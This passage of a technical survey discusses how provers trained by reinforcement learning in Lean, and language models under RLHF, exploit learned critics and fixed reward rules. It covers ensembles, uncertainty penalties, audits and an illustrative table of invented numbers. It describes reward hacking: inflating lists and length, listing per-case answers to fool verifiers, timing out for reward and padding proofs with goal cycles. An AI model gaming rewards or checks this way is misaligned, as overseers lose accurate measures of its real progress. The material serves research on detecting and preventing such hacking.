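When one critic is fooled, every rule ranks D below H, even the plain mean. When four are fooled, only the minimum does, although raising c to 2 would also put the penalized mean for D (0.54) below that for H (0.59). When all five are fooled, the critics' scores are almost identical and no rule ranks D below H.

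The mean does well in the first row because the scores lie between 0 and 1, so one fooled critic in five can raise it by at most 0.2. Reward models for language usually have unbounded scores. But 0.2 can be enough on a hard theorem. If every critic gave H only 0.05, D would score higher than H under all three rules, even with only one critic fooled. The minimum has the opposite weakness, since a single critic that is too pessimistic can cause a good state to be rejected.

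### The first experiments

Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested all three rules on language models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). As in the overoptimization study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a larger "gold" model stood in for human judgement. Coste's team trained five small reward models on its labels, using the same data but different random seeds. In one version, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between human annotators.

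They first used best-of-n, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. Compared with a single reward model, the ensembles improved the final gold score by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% (70% in the abstract) with noisy ones. With noisy labels, optimizing the ensemble's mean still led to overoptimization, but optimizing the minimum or the penalized mean did not.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimization but eliminated it only when combined with a KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from its starting point. A coefficient of 0.01 was enough and did not noticeably reduce performance, whereas a single reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which did reduce it. With noisy labels, the variance between the five models rose by a factor of about 2.5 when the policy trained on their mean, but by only about 20% with the uncertainty penalty. The policy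 trained on the mean had evidently moved towards answers that only some of the models overrated.

Wrong labels in Lean are less random than the ones Coste and colleagues flipped, because a prover that lacks a lemma can fail on every state that needs it. Five critics trained on these labels would all learn to underrate those states, so their scores would differ little.

*Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles* (Zhai, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to build ensembles with fewer resources. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers trained only 1.25% of the parameters. Ensemble members trained with ordinary LoRA turned out too similar, so the researchers added a term to the training loss that pushes the members' weights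 apart.

Even with this term, a policy trained on the mean score of five ensemble members clearly overoptimized on a summarization task. Subtracting the standard deviation of the members' scores stopped this, lowering the policy's learned score but raising its gold score. Subtracting the variance instead would change the size of the penalty. In the first row of the table, the variance is 0.10 and the standard deviation is 0.32, so with the same coefficient the standard deviation would deduct about three times as much.

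Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models at each size had almost the same accuracy on familiar data but often disagreed about the answers that optimization favoured, especially if they came from different pretraining runs.

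In best-of-n selection on a summarization task, summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting policy's 85.3% of the time on average, as judged by a larger reward model. An ensemble whose members shared their pretraining reached 87.3%, and one whose members were pretrained separately reached 90%. The rule for combining the members' scores mattered less. The mean was usually the best or close to it, and the minimum did worse than the alternatives overall.

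No ensemble prevented every kind of hacking. About 8% of the assistant answers in the training data contained lists, but about 50% of the model's answers did after reinforcement learning. Summaries doubled in length, while models trained for factual accuracy instead wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but that far from the training data all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

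### Shared errors

More recent work has made this limit precise. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, use a standard formula for how many independent critics an ensemble is worth. If k critics have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, the number is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Five critics are equivalent to 2.3 independent ones when ρ = 0.3, but to only 1.2 when ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, adding critics cannot raise this above 1.25. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests on language models, four judges were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

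They also prove that disagreement among critics can't reveal an error that all the critics share. Suppose five critics all give a state 0.9. They are all right if its true success rate is 0.9, and all wrong by 0.9 if it is 0. The scores are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the scores can distinguish them. Only outside evidence can, and in Lean a kernel-checked attempt provides it.

One attempt is a noisy measurement, and Afrin and Shihab show that such noise is indistinguishable from an error shared by all the critics. Two independent measurements solve this problem. In Lean, an auditor could make two attempts from each state, record each result y as 1 for a proof and 0 otherwise, and average the product (V − y_1)(V − y_2). The product's expected value at each state is (V − P)^2, the squared error of the ensemble's score V against the true success rate P. At H, where V is 0.6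 and P is 0.8, this is 0.04. Squaring the error from a single attempt would give 0.20 on average, mostly from noise. Unlike in the value–success gap, overestimates and underestimates don't cancel out in this measure.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the reward models' errors average out to zero, the true reward of a policy trained on an ensemble of n models approaches the optimum at a rate of 1/√n, so halving the remaining loss takes roughly four times as many models. If the models share a bias, adding more of them doesn't remove the loss from that bias.

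The evidence that cautious rules work better than the mean has also weakened. Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. The mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and the penalized mean for 13 each, and the best single judge for 9. However, the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, so the test could hardly have detected a modest difference between the rules.

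Using models from different families in an ensemble doesn't guarantee protection from exploitation either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), four language models from different families, including the one being trained, judged solutions to school mathematics problems, and the reward was their average score. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. The result doesn't show how well the minimum score or an uncertainty penalty would have worked.

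### Getting critics to disagree usefully

The ensemble for Lean that needs the least compute would consist of five critics fine-tuned from one base model on Mathlib proofs, with different random seeds. This is close to the worst case, because all five would learn from the same finished proofs and would probably give D too high a score. The explanation from Eisenstein and colleagues concerns inputs far from the training data, but D could fool a whole ensemble because it resembles that data so closely.

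Using different base models should help, and a project can take existing ones instead of pretraining its own. It could also train each critic on different theorems, but each would then have less data. Coste and colleagues gave every ensemble member the full dataset because smaller datasets led to worse reward models.

Training critics to predict different things may be the most promising way to make them disagree in Lean, though none of these experiments tested it. One critic could predict the chance of success, another the number of remaining steps, and a third whether the kernel will accept a refutation. The third would learn from refuted states, so it could give D a low score even when the step counter predicts a short proof. Two step counters trained only on finished proofs would have the same blind spot even if they came from different base models.

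The program must put the critics' scores on a common scale before combining them. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that when a reward model is trained on comparisons, its scores for a prompt can all shift by any constant, so the minimum across models is meaningless. Critics that count steps or only rank states need their outputs converted to measured success rates, as in an audit.

The ensemble could also include a program that tests small numbers and returns 0 when it finds a counterexample to a goal. Its errors would be largely unrelated to those of the learned critics. It should act as a veto, because averaging its 0 with five scores of 0.9 would still give D a score of 0.75.

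### Cheaper estimates of uncertainty

Five full critics take about five times the memory and scoring time of one. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead. Its last layer turns an input into a list of numbers, the embedding e, and computes the score from that. The uncertainty is

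U = b √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where b is a constant and M summarizes the embeddings of all the training examples. U is small if the training data contained many similar embeddings and large if it contained few. Suppose embeddings have just two numbers and the training data contain 100 examples at (1, 0) and one at (0, 1). With a standard correction that adds 1 to each diagonal entry of M, U is 0.10b for another example at (1, 0) and 0.71b for one at (0, 1).

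In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, this estimate rose as the learned reward moved away from the gold reward. On summarization, it tracked that gap more reliably than the disagreement between three smaller reward models of roughly the same total size. When they used each estimate as a penalty in reinforcement learning, evaluators preferred the last-layer version's summaries in 64% of comparisons and the ensemble version's in 26%.

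*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applies a similar idea to LoRA. After training, the method estimates how far the added weights could vary and still fit the data, then calculates how much this would change each score. Subtracting this uncertainty from the score reduced overoptimization in best-of-n sampling. Variance and standard deviation worked about equally well as penalties, though variance was perhaps slightly better. The results don't cover reinforcement learning, where the policy can move much further from the training data.

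*RewardUQ* (2026) compared four approaches to estimating uncertainty in reward models: several small output heads on one model, LoRA ensembles, randomly switching off parts of a model, and a Bayesian last layer. None was consistently best. Model size and initialization mattered most, and methods that relied on fixed embeddings did much better when the base model had already learned to predict rewards. For Lean, this suggests fine-tuning the base model on proof states before adding a last-layer estimate. *RewardUQ* measured the quality of the estimates but didn't test them in reinforcement learning.

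For process reward models, *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) proposes predicting a distribution over rewards for each step. But a single critic can still be confidently wrong, however it represents uncertainty. If the embedding of n < n^2 is close to those of many provable inequalities, a last-layer method will also assign D low uncertainty.

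### Unfamiliar but correct ideas

An uncertainty penalty can't distinguish an exploit from a good idea that is rare in the training data. Suppose a prover introduces an unusual lemma that makes a hard theorem easy. Two critics give the new state 0.9 and three give it 0.1, so the mean is 0.42 and the penalty, with c = 1, is 0.15. A dead end with the same five scores gets the same reward. This is a serious drawback in theorem proving, where the hardest problems may need steps that are rare in that data.

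Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that their penalty can be too conservative towards good answers. The penalty can also perpetuate itself, because if the prover avoids disputed states, it produces no new attempts from them to show which of the critics' scores were right.

Zhang and colleagues argue that penalizing each answer separately is too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst about every answer at once. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the single plausible reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. On summarization, it beat a per-answer penalty based on the same uncertainty estimate by 67% to 30%. But AdvPO also compares the policy's answers with good reference answers, and the full method beat a version without them by 74% to 17%, so the gain from being less pessimistic could be much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

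More caution doesn't guarantee less hacking either. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that keeping a model closer to its reference model during training on fixed data can worsen reward hacking in later online training. An ensemble penalty is a different kind of caution, but the result is a reason to test such measures in the training run itself.

### Using disagreement to choose what to check

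In Lean, when the critics disagree about a proof state, the program can also relabel that state by attempting proofs and checking them with the kernel. It can then drop the uncertainty penalty if several attempts succeed, so an unusual but provable lemma would lose its penalty after a few proofs. A dead end would keep the penalty, or get a score of 0 once refuted.

*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of selection on mathematics in ordinary language. The researchers trained a PRM with several output heads and asked a stronger language model to label only the solutions on which the heads disagreed or their average prediction was uncertain. With half the labels, the PRM matched one trained on all 100,000 solutions. It scored 3.3 percentage points higher than a PRM trained on the same number of randomly chosen solutions.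 Performance improved with the number of heads up to about 32, whereas four or five ensemble members were enough for Coste and colleagues.

Selection by disagreement doesn't always work this well. Afrin and Shihab cite an earlier study by Gleave and Irving in which it did no better than random selection for language reward models. This may be because the ensemble members were too similar.

Duan and colleagues' second criterion, an average score near 0.5, also fits Lean less well. Their PRM judges whether a step is right or wrong, so a score of 0.5 means the judgment is uncertain. A critic that predicts the chance of success may give 0.5 because the prover succeeds half the time. If all the critics agree on 0.5, further attempts will probably do little to improve them. If their scores range from 0.1 to 0.9, a few attempts can show which critics are wrong.

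Disagreement among critics should guide only part of the checking, because it won't flag a state that every critic overrates. Lean has an advantage over Duan and colleagues' setting because its labels come from proof attempts and the kernel, whereas a language model judge may share the PRM's errors.

### Where to put the penalty

A program can subtract the uncertainty penalty from the reward at every step or include it in the potential, the function of the state used in potential-based shaping. These choices can have very different effects. Suppose a correct but unusual proof takes 20 steps, the critics' variance is 0.10 at every state, c is 1 and the shaping weight λ is 0.5. Subtracting the penalty at every step lowers the total reward by 20 × 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.0, which equals the outcome reward for finding the proof.

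This also creates new incentives. The prover loses less on a failed attempt if it gives up early, and it can reduce the deduction from 1.0 to 0.05 by packing all 20 tactics into one command. Zhai and colleagues subtract the average uncertainty from the penalty, so answers with below-average uncertainty gain a little. That works when each answer receives one score. If a Lean program subtracted the average at every step, the prover could earn reward by adding harmless steps in familiar states.

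The alternative is to define the potential as

Φ(s) = λ × (mean score − c × variance)

and pay only for changes in it. With no discounting, the prover then loses 0.05 when it enters the disputed region and gets it back when it leaves. Staying there for 20 steps costs no more than staying for one, so the unusual proof keeps its full outcome reward.

The penalty is then subject to the same limits as the rest of the potential. With a terminal potential of zero, it cancels out of full returns. If the prover keeps the final potential, the penalty affects full returns, but only once per attempt. With four critics fooled, stopping at D would earn 0.10λ less than without the penalty, which still leaves D slightly ahead of H in the table.

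In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the penalty to the learner's value estimates. Their method gives the lowest possible value to any next token that the reward model's training data don't support in that context, and aims to leave the other values unchanged. Their reward model had ranked pairs of answers correctly 75.9% of the time when the answers contained only supported tokens, but 58.1% when they didn't.

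This rule would be the strictest penalty if applied to Lean tactics, because it would give an unfamiliar tactic the lowest value even if the tactic led to a proof. But once the kernel has accepted a proof that uses the tactic in a particular state, the program can remove the penalty for that tactic in that state.

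## Running the defences together, and the case for no learned reward

A training program can combine the defences in one loop, with a regular audit that determines how much weight the critic gets. The simpler option is to use no learned reward, and the evidence from Lean doesn't yet rule that out.

### One training loop

Before training, the designer divides the theorems into three sets, for training, auditing and final testing. The designer also saves a copy of the prover to finish proofs in every audit, and measures the value–success gap before switching on the shaping reward. Each round then has eight steps:

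1. **Collect.** The prover makes several attempts at each theorem in a training batch.
2. **Verify.** The kernel checks every finished proof from the original statement, and the program checks the axioms used. A valid proof earns 1 and anything else 0.
3. **Score.** One fixed version of the critics scores the first and last state of each attempt. A state's score V is the critics' average minus their variance, or 0 if the kernel has accepted a refutation. A finished proof scores 1. The shaping reward F is V(last) − V(first).
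4. **Update.** An attempt's advantage is its outcome reward plus λF, minus the group's mean. λ never exceeds 0.1.
5. **Audit.** Every 20 updates, the prover attempts the audit theorems. The saved copy tries to finish proofs from a random sample of the states reached and from the highest-scoring ones.
6. **Mine and relabel.** The program picks high-scoring and disputed states from failed attempts at training theorems, then searches for proofs and refutations.
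7. **Retrain.** After an alarm, or after ten audits without one, the critics train on the new labels. The designer rejects a new version that scores a held-out set of refuted states higher than the old one did.
8. **Adjust λ**, using the result of step 5.

Step 3 lets a failed attempt keep its final score, because the stricter form of potential-based shaping cancels out of full returns. The dead end D can therefore still earn more than H until the critics improve. Step 4 omits GRPO's division by the standard deviation, because dividing would cancel λ when every attempt fails. Omitting it may do little harm. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared dividing by the group's standard deviation, by the batch's, and not at all, and found similar performance. However, those runs used mathematics problems with checkable answers and no shaping reward.

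Studying the training logs more closely can't replace the audit. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) considers training with automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers, and proves that the complete training record gives no advantage in detecting those errors. Its proposed correction needs correctness labels from auditing some of the answers.

### A rule for adjusting λ

Designers usually set the weight on an extra reward by hand and leave it fixed, as *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes. A simple automatic rule starts from

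z = (current gap − baseline gap) / standard error of the difference

- If z is above 2, halve λ.
- If z is between 1 and 2, leave λ unchanged.
- If z is below 1, raise λ by 10%, up to its cap.

If nothing has changed, z exceeds 2 by chance in about one audit in 44. A false alarm does little harm, since eight audits without another alarm undo its effect. After a real alarm, this slow recovery gives the critics time to improve before their scores count fully again.

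The table shows the rule applied to six audits of the highest-scoring states. All the numbers are invented. The standard error of the difference is 0.03, which requires about 600 states per audit if half the attempts succeed.

| Audit | Critics | Baseline gap | Current gap | z | λ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Version 1 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.7 | 0.100 (at the cap) |
| 2 | Version 1 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.0 | 0.050 |
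| 3 | Version 2 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 1.7 | 0.050 |
| 4 | Version 2 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 0.055 |
| 5 | Version 2 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.3 | 0.061 |
| 6 | Version 2 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 3.0 | 0.030 |

The second audit triggers an alarm, so the program halves λ and retrains the critics. The gap shrinks, and λ begins to rise again. By the sixth audit the prover has found another kind of overrated state, and the process starts again.

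Comparing with a baseline matters because a critic can be too strict overall and still become exploitable. *SeekJudge* (2026) trained computer-using agents with three learned judges as rewards, and also checked every attempt with fixed rules. Over 75 training steps, one judge's pass rate rose 25.0 percentage points more than the rule-based pass rate. Another judge, OS-Themis, passed fewer attempts than the rules throughout, but the gap between its pass rate and theirs still moved from −16.9 to −13.9 points. An alarm set to go off only above zero would have missed this small change, and could have missed a larger one.

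Some existing methods also adjust reward weights automatically, but not all of them suit a critic. *JudgePanel* (2026) raises a reward's weight quickly when the reward falls below a target and lowers it cautiously once the target is met. This worked better than fixed weights for training a language model as a judge. With a proof-progress critic, the same method would put the most pressure on the prover to raise its scores when it was having trouble raising them through real progress.

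Constrained PPO, a 2023 method that Dai and colleagues describe, comes closer. It first trains a policy on the learned reward alone to find the point where a more reliable "gold" score stops improving. Later runs limit how far they optimize the learned reward. Dai and colleagues found that the original smoothing kept the weights high for too long after the policy had returned within its limit, so they replaced it with a simple clip. For Lean, the larger problem is that every retrained critic would need a new run to find its limit.

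In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) compare a policy trained on the task reward alone with one that also receives a bonus for exploring. If the second earns less task reward than the first, a multiplier α increases and the bonus's weight relative to the task reward, 1/(1 + α), falls. Across 61 Atari games, this gave consistent gains without tuning the weight for each game. The method matched the better of the two simpler approaches in both *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the bonus helps, and *James Bond*, where it hurts.

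The same comparison would be a useful second alarm in Lean. It measures verified proofs directly, so it could catch harm that leaves the value–success gap unchanged. But on theorems that neither policy solves, both would score zero, even if the critic was badly misleading one of them. Training a second prover also takes more compute, although Chen and colleagues reduce the extra compute by sharing most of the network between the two provers.

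### How the defences interfere with each other

Retraining the critics makes the old baseline useless. To produce a new one, the new critics should score the states that the starting prover reached. The random sample needs no new proof attempts, because the earlier results are still valid, but the highest-scoring sample needs some, because the new critics will rank different states at the top.

The shortcut of using the current prover's gap as the new baseline hides any increase that has already occurred. If the starting prover's gap was 0.08 and the current prover's is 0.20, the 0.12 increase counts as normal, and the alarm goes off only if the gap grows further.

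Neither the prover nor the critics may train on the audit theorems, either. If a third of the audit states came from training theorems and the critics had memorized their outcomes, a gap of 0.21 would appear as 0.14, and the second audit in the table would have looked as harmless as the first. The data must be split by theorem, not by state, because different attempts at one theorem often reach nearly identical states. The final test needs a third set of theorems because the audits influence λ and the choice of critics.

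An uncertainty penalty can also hide the gap between the critics' average score and the success rate. Suppose the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.60 while success stays at 0.40, so the gap doubles from 0.10 to 0.20. If the variance between critics rises from 0.02 to 0.12 over the same period, the average minus the variance stays at 0.48, and an audit of this penalized score shows a constant gap of 0.08.

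The penalty works here in the sense that the prover earns no extra reward on average, but the critics' estimates are increasingly wrong for the states the prover visits. If later training makes those estimates converge on the same wrong value, the penalty disappears and the error reaches the reward. An audit should therefore report both the penalized and unpenalized gaps, and the rule for λ should use the unpenalized gap.

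Lowering λ can also make an exploit disappear without correcting the critics. They may still score D as highly as before, while the prover visits it less often because the reward there is smaller. If λ then rises again, the reward for returning to D rises too. It is safer to keep λ low until the critics have trained on the states that caused the alarm, and to use those states' theorems only for training from then on.

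### The case for no learned reward

A sceptic could reply that most of these defences are needed only because the designer chose to use a learned reward. The outcome reward has no critic to exploit, so it needs no ensemble, relabeling or penalty, and the compute they use could go to more proof attempts. One of the relabeling schedules described earlier added 63% to the number of attempts. Using those extra attempts for training instead would increase the group size from eight to 13. If the prover solves a theorem 1% of the time, the chance that a group contains a proof would rise from 7.7% to 12.2%.

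Work outside Lean gives this view some support. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a language model trained for reasoning, describes reward hacking with a learned model of helpfulness and warns that it can reduce performance on complex reasoning. *Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) found that two models trained by reinforcement learning to solve problems judged solution steps better than dedicated PRMs, although they had not been trained to judge steps. If provers behave the same way, training on outcomes might teach them to recognize progress without a separate critic.

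A prover can keep a learned critic without using it as a reward. Hubert and colleagues use AlphaProof's learned value only to guide the search, and they train the prover on proofs and disproofs that Lean has verified. The fixed reward of −1 per tactic can still encourage step packing. Wang and colleagues attribute the more concentrated proofs of their later prover to a similar penalty per tactic.

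Hubert and colleagues also address sparse rewards by changing the problems instead of the reward. For a theorem that search can't solve, AlphaProof generates related variants, such as simplifications and generalizations, and trains on those. This raised the share solved by 15 percentage points on two sets of hard competition problems, compared with 12 hours of search per problem on one of Google's AI chips. It can take hundreds of chip-days per problem, so using it in place of a critic would require a lot of compute.

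Some evidence favours learned rewards. *PRO-CUA* (2026), on agents that use a computer, compared learned step rewards with rule-based ones on the same successful attempts. The learned rewards did better, raising the success rate from 27.5% before training to nearly 37%. Rules may be a poor measure of progress in that setting, whereas Lean can at least check whether each step is legal.

### Rewards from Lean's own messages

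The most direct alternative to a learned critic is the reward that Kim and Yun based on Lean's error messages. They trained two 7-billion-parameter provers, using four attempts per theorem. The table shows the share of problems solved within 64 attempts. ProofNet is a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

| Prover and benchmark | Before training | Outcome reward only | Outcome + tactic rewards |
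|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean, miniF2F | 56.7% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| STP-Lean, ProofNet | 19.1% | 19.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, miniF2F | 57.2% | 57.4% | 57.8% |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, ProofNet | 17.7% | 17.6% | 18.5% |

On miniF2F, the tactic rewards raise STP-Lean's score by 1.3 points over the outcome reward alone, or about three problems. With 32 attempts, the tactic rewards beat the outcome reward in all four comparisons, by 0.8 to 1.4 points, so the benefit is probably real, though small. They also required almost no extra computation, because Lean was already checking the proofs.

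Their program combines the two rewards by adding a tactic's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean outcome, to the outcome advantage at the tactic's first token. It doesn't divide the tactic's advantage by a standard deviation, as GRPO would, so small tactic rewards stay small even when every attempt fails.

Although these rewards resemble potential-based shaping, Kim and Yun claim no guarantee of optimality, because the theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell requires each state to have one potential, whatever happens afterwards. Kim and Yun work out the potential backwards from the end of each attempt, so the same state can have different potentials in different attempts. A failed attempt with rewards of −0.05, −0.05 and −0.1 gives the starting state a potential of 0.2, while a successful three-tactic proof of the same theorem, with a reward of 1 per tactic, gives it −3.

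*Leanabell-Prover-V2* tested three other rules, added to the reward only when a proof succeeded. The first used the number of tactics. The second scored tactics by type, giving higher values to powerful automation such as `ring` and `linarith`. The third was the goal-count reward mentioned earlier.

| Reward | miniF2F, 32 attempts | Difference from outcome reward |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 68.4% | – |
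| With tactic count | 69.2% | +2 problems |
| With tactic type | 68.0% | −1 problem |
| With goal count | 67.2% | −3 problems |

The paper gives no error bars, and differences this small could easily be due to chance. The small gain from counting tactics is also hard to interpret. According to the text, fewer tactics are a sign of a better proof, but the formula as printed rewards longer proofs more.

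The test also provides little evidence about the hardest theorems, because the rules gave no reward for failed attempts and the training set contained only theorems that the starting model had solved in one to four of eight attempts. At most, it shows that these rules didn't clearly improve on the outcome reward where that reward already worked.

### How a prover can game fixed rules

A rule-based reward has no learned errors, but a prover can exploit whatever the rule leaves out. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave language models puzzles that required a general rule, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with automatically checked rewards often listed the answer for each train instead, which satisfied a checker that looked only at the answers. The models without such training didn't do this.

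The goal-count reward has a similar hole. Its formula is

max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

Opening a trivial side goal raises the number of open goals from one to two and earns 0. Closing it brings the number back to one and earns 0.5. If the program adds up these rewards, the prover can repeat the cycle and collect 0.5 each time. Averaging over tactics doesn't solve the problem, because adding ten such cycles to a ten-tactic proof that keeps one goal open until the end raises its average reward from 0.1 to 0.2.

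The tactic-type reward is also an average, so a prover could raise it by adding unnecessary calls to powerful tactics. Rewarding only successful proofs prevents the prover from using either trick to get reward for a failed proof, but it could still learn to pad its proofs.

Kim and Yun's rules contain a smaller loophole. If Lean takes more than 15 seconds to check an attempt, the attempt counts as a failure and all its tactic rewards are 0. Tactics in other failed attempts get −0.05 or −0.1, so a prover that can't find a proof gets a slightly higher reward by writing an attempt that times out. Kim and Yun don't report that this happened. Giving timeouts the same −0.1 as errors would close the loophole.

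A more basic limit is that Lean's messages show whether a step is legal, not whether it helps. On n ≤ n^2, the move to D and the case split that leads to H both get −0.05 in a failed attempt. A proof through H earns 1 for each tactic, so the prover eventually learns to prefer the split. If the prover never finds a proof, the rule can't distinguish the two steps.

The rule can discourage useful risks. If a promising tactic produces an error 60% of the time and none of the proof attempts succeeds, its average reward is 0.4 × (−0.05) + 0.6 × (−0.1) = −0.08, which is worse than the −0.05 for an error-free but pointless tactic.

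Kim and Yun show legal but unproductive steps in a failed proof of a 2019 Olympiad problem about functions on the integers. Their prover substituted nine pairs of small numbers into the given equation, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic that couldn't handle the remaining goal. Lean reported the first error at `omega`, and the nine substitutions received the same reward as useful steps would have in a failed attempt.

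This is a mild failure compared with the move to D under a bad critic. The Lean rule gives the dead end no advantage over H, while the bad critic scores it higher. But a good critic could score H higher on a theorem the prover has never solved, which none of these fixed rules can do.

### An experiment that could decide

Neither of these Lean studies tested a learned reward. A useful comparison would start every run from the same prover and give each the same total compute, including compute for scoring, relabeling and running Lean.

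| Training reward | What the run would show |
|---|---|
| Outcome only, with extra attempts | How well the prover does without a critic |
| Outcome + Lean's tactic messages | Whether fixed rules are enough |
| Outcome + critic, no defences | Whether the prover exploits the critic |
| Outcome + critic, all defences | Whether the learned reward is worth its cost |
| All defences except one (five versions) | What each defence contributes |

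Each of the five versions would make one change: restore the full score at every step, fix λ at a high value, leave out hard negatives, stop relabeling, or replace the ensemble with a single critic. The main result would be the number of verified proofs on held-out theorems, with every prover given the same number of attempts. The value–success gap would be secondary, because a method can keep the gap small without helping the prover. The gap is still essential in the run without defences, where it would help show whether the prover exploits the critic. If the prover never does so in that run, the experiment can't show that any defence prevents exploitation.

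*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* is a good model for this design. It removed one part of its training method at a time, gave each run 16,000 GPU-hours, and measured progress on 1,000 held-out problems. It also repeated the full method three times to estimate the error margin on the final pass rate, which was about 2 percentage points.

Their results also show that removing one part at a time can hide how much that part contributes. Most of the reduced versions reached similar pass rates because other parts made up for the missing one. Higher numerical precision in the model's last layer made little difference to the complete method, but in an earlier, simpler setup it had raised the estimated final pass rate from 52% to 61%. Relabeling and hard negatives overlap in a similar way, so the experiment should also test each defence on its own.

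Testing each of the nine settings in the table three times would take 27 runs. Kim and Yun's training took about 22 hours on four GPUs, so 27 runs at that scale would take roughly 2,400 GPU-hours. At 16,000 GPU-hours per run, the total would be 432,000. Many research groups could run the smaller version, but it might end before the prover finds an exploit. The scaling study found that some training choices became unstable only after about 4,000 GPU-hours.

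The test theorems also need to be hard enough to leave the prover room to improve. According to *Numina Fuse* (2026), by September 2026 several systems had reported solving all 672 Lean problems in PutnamBench, a benchmark of university competition problems. A small prover could still improve on PutnamBench, but a leading one would need harder theorems. Hubert and colleagues reserved the Putnam problems from even-numbered years since 1990 for testing. A similar split by source would keep close variants of the test theorems out of training.

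Averages over the whole test set could hide the critic's effect on the hardest theorems, so the experiment should report results separately for theorems that the starting prover fails to prove in, say, 256 attempts. If the defended critic doesn't lead to more verified proofs of these theorems than the outcome reward with extra attempts, the outcome reward is the better choice because it is simpler.
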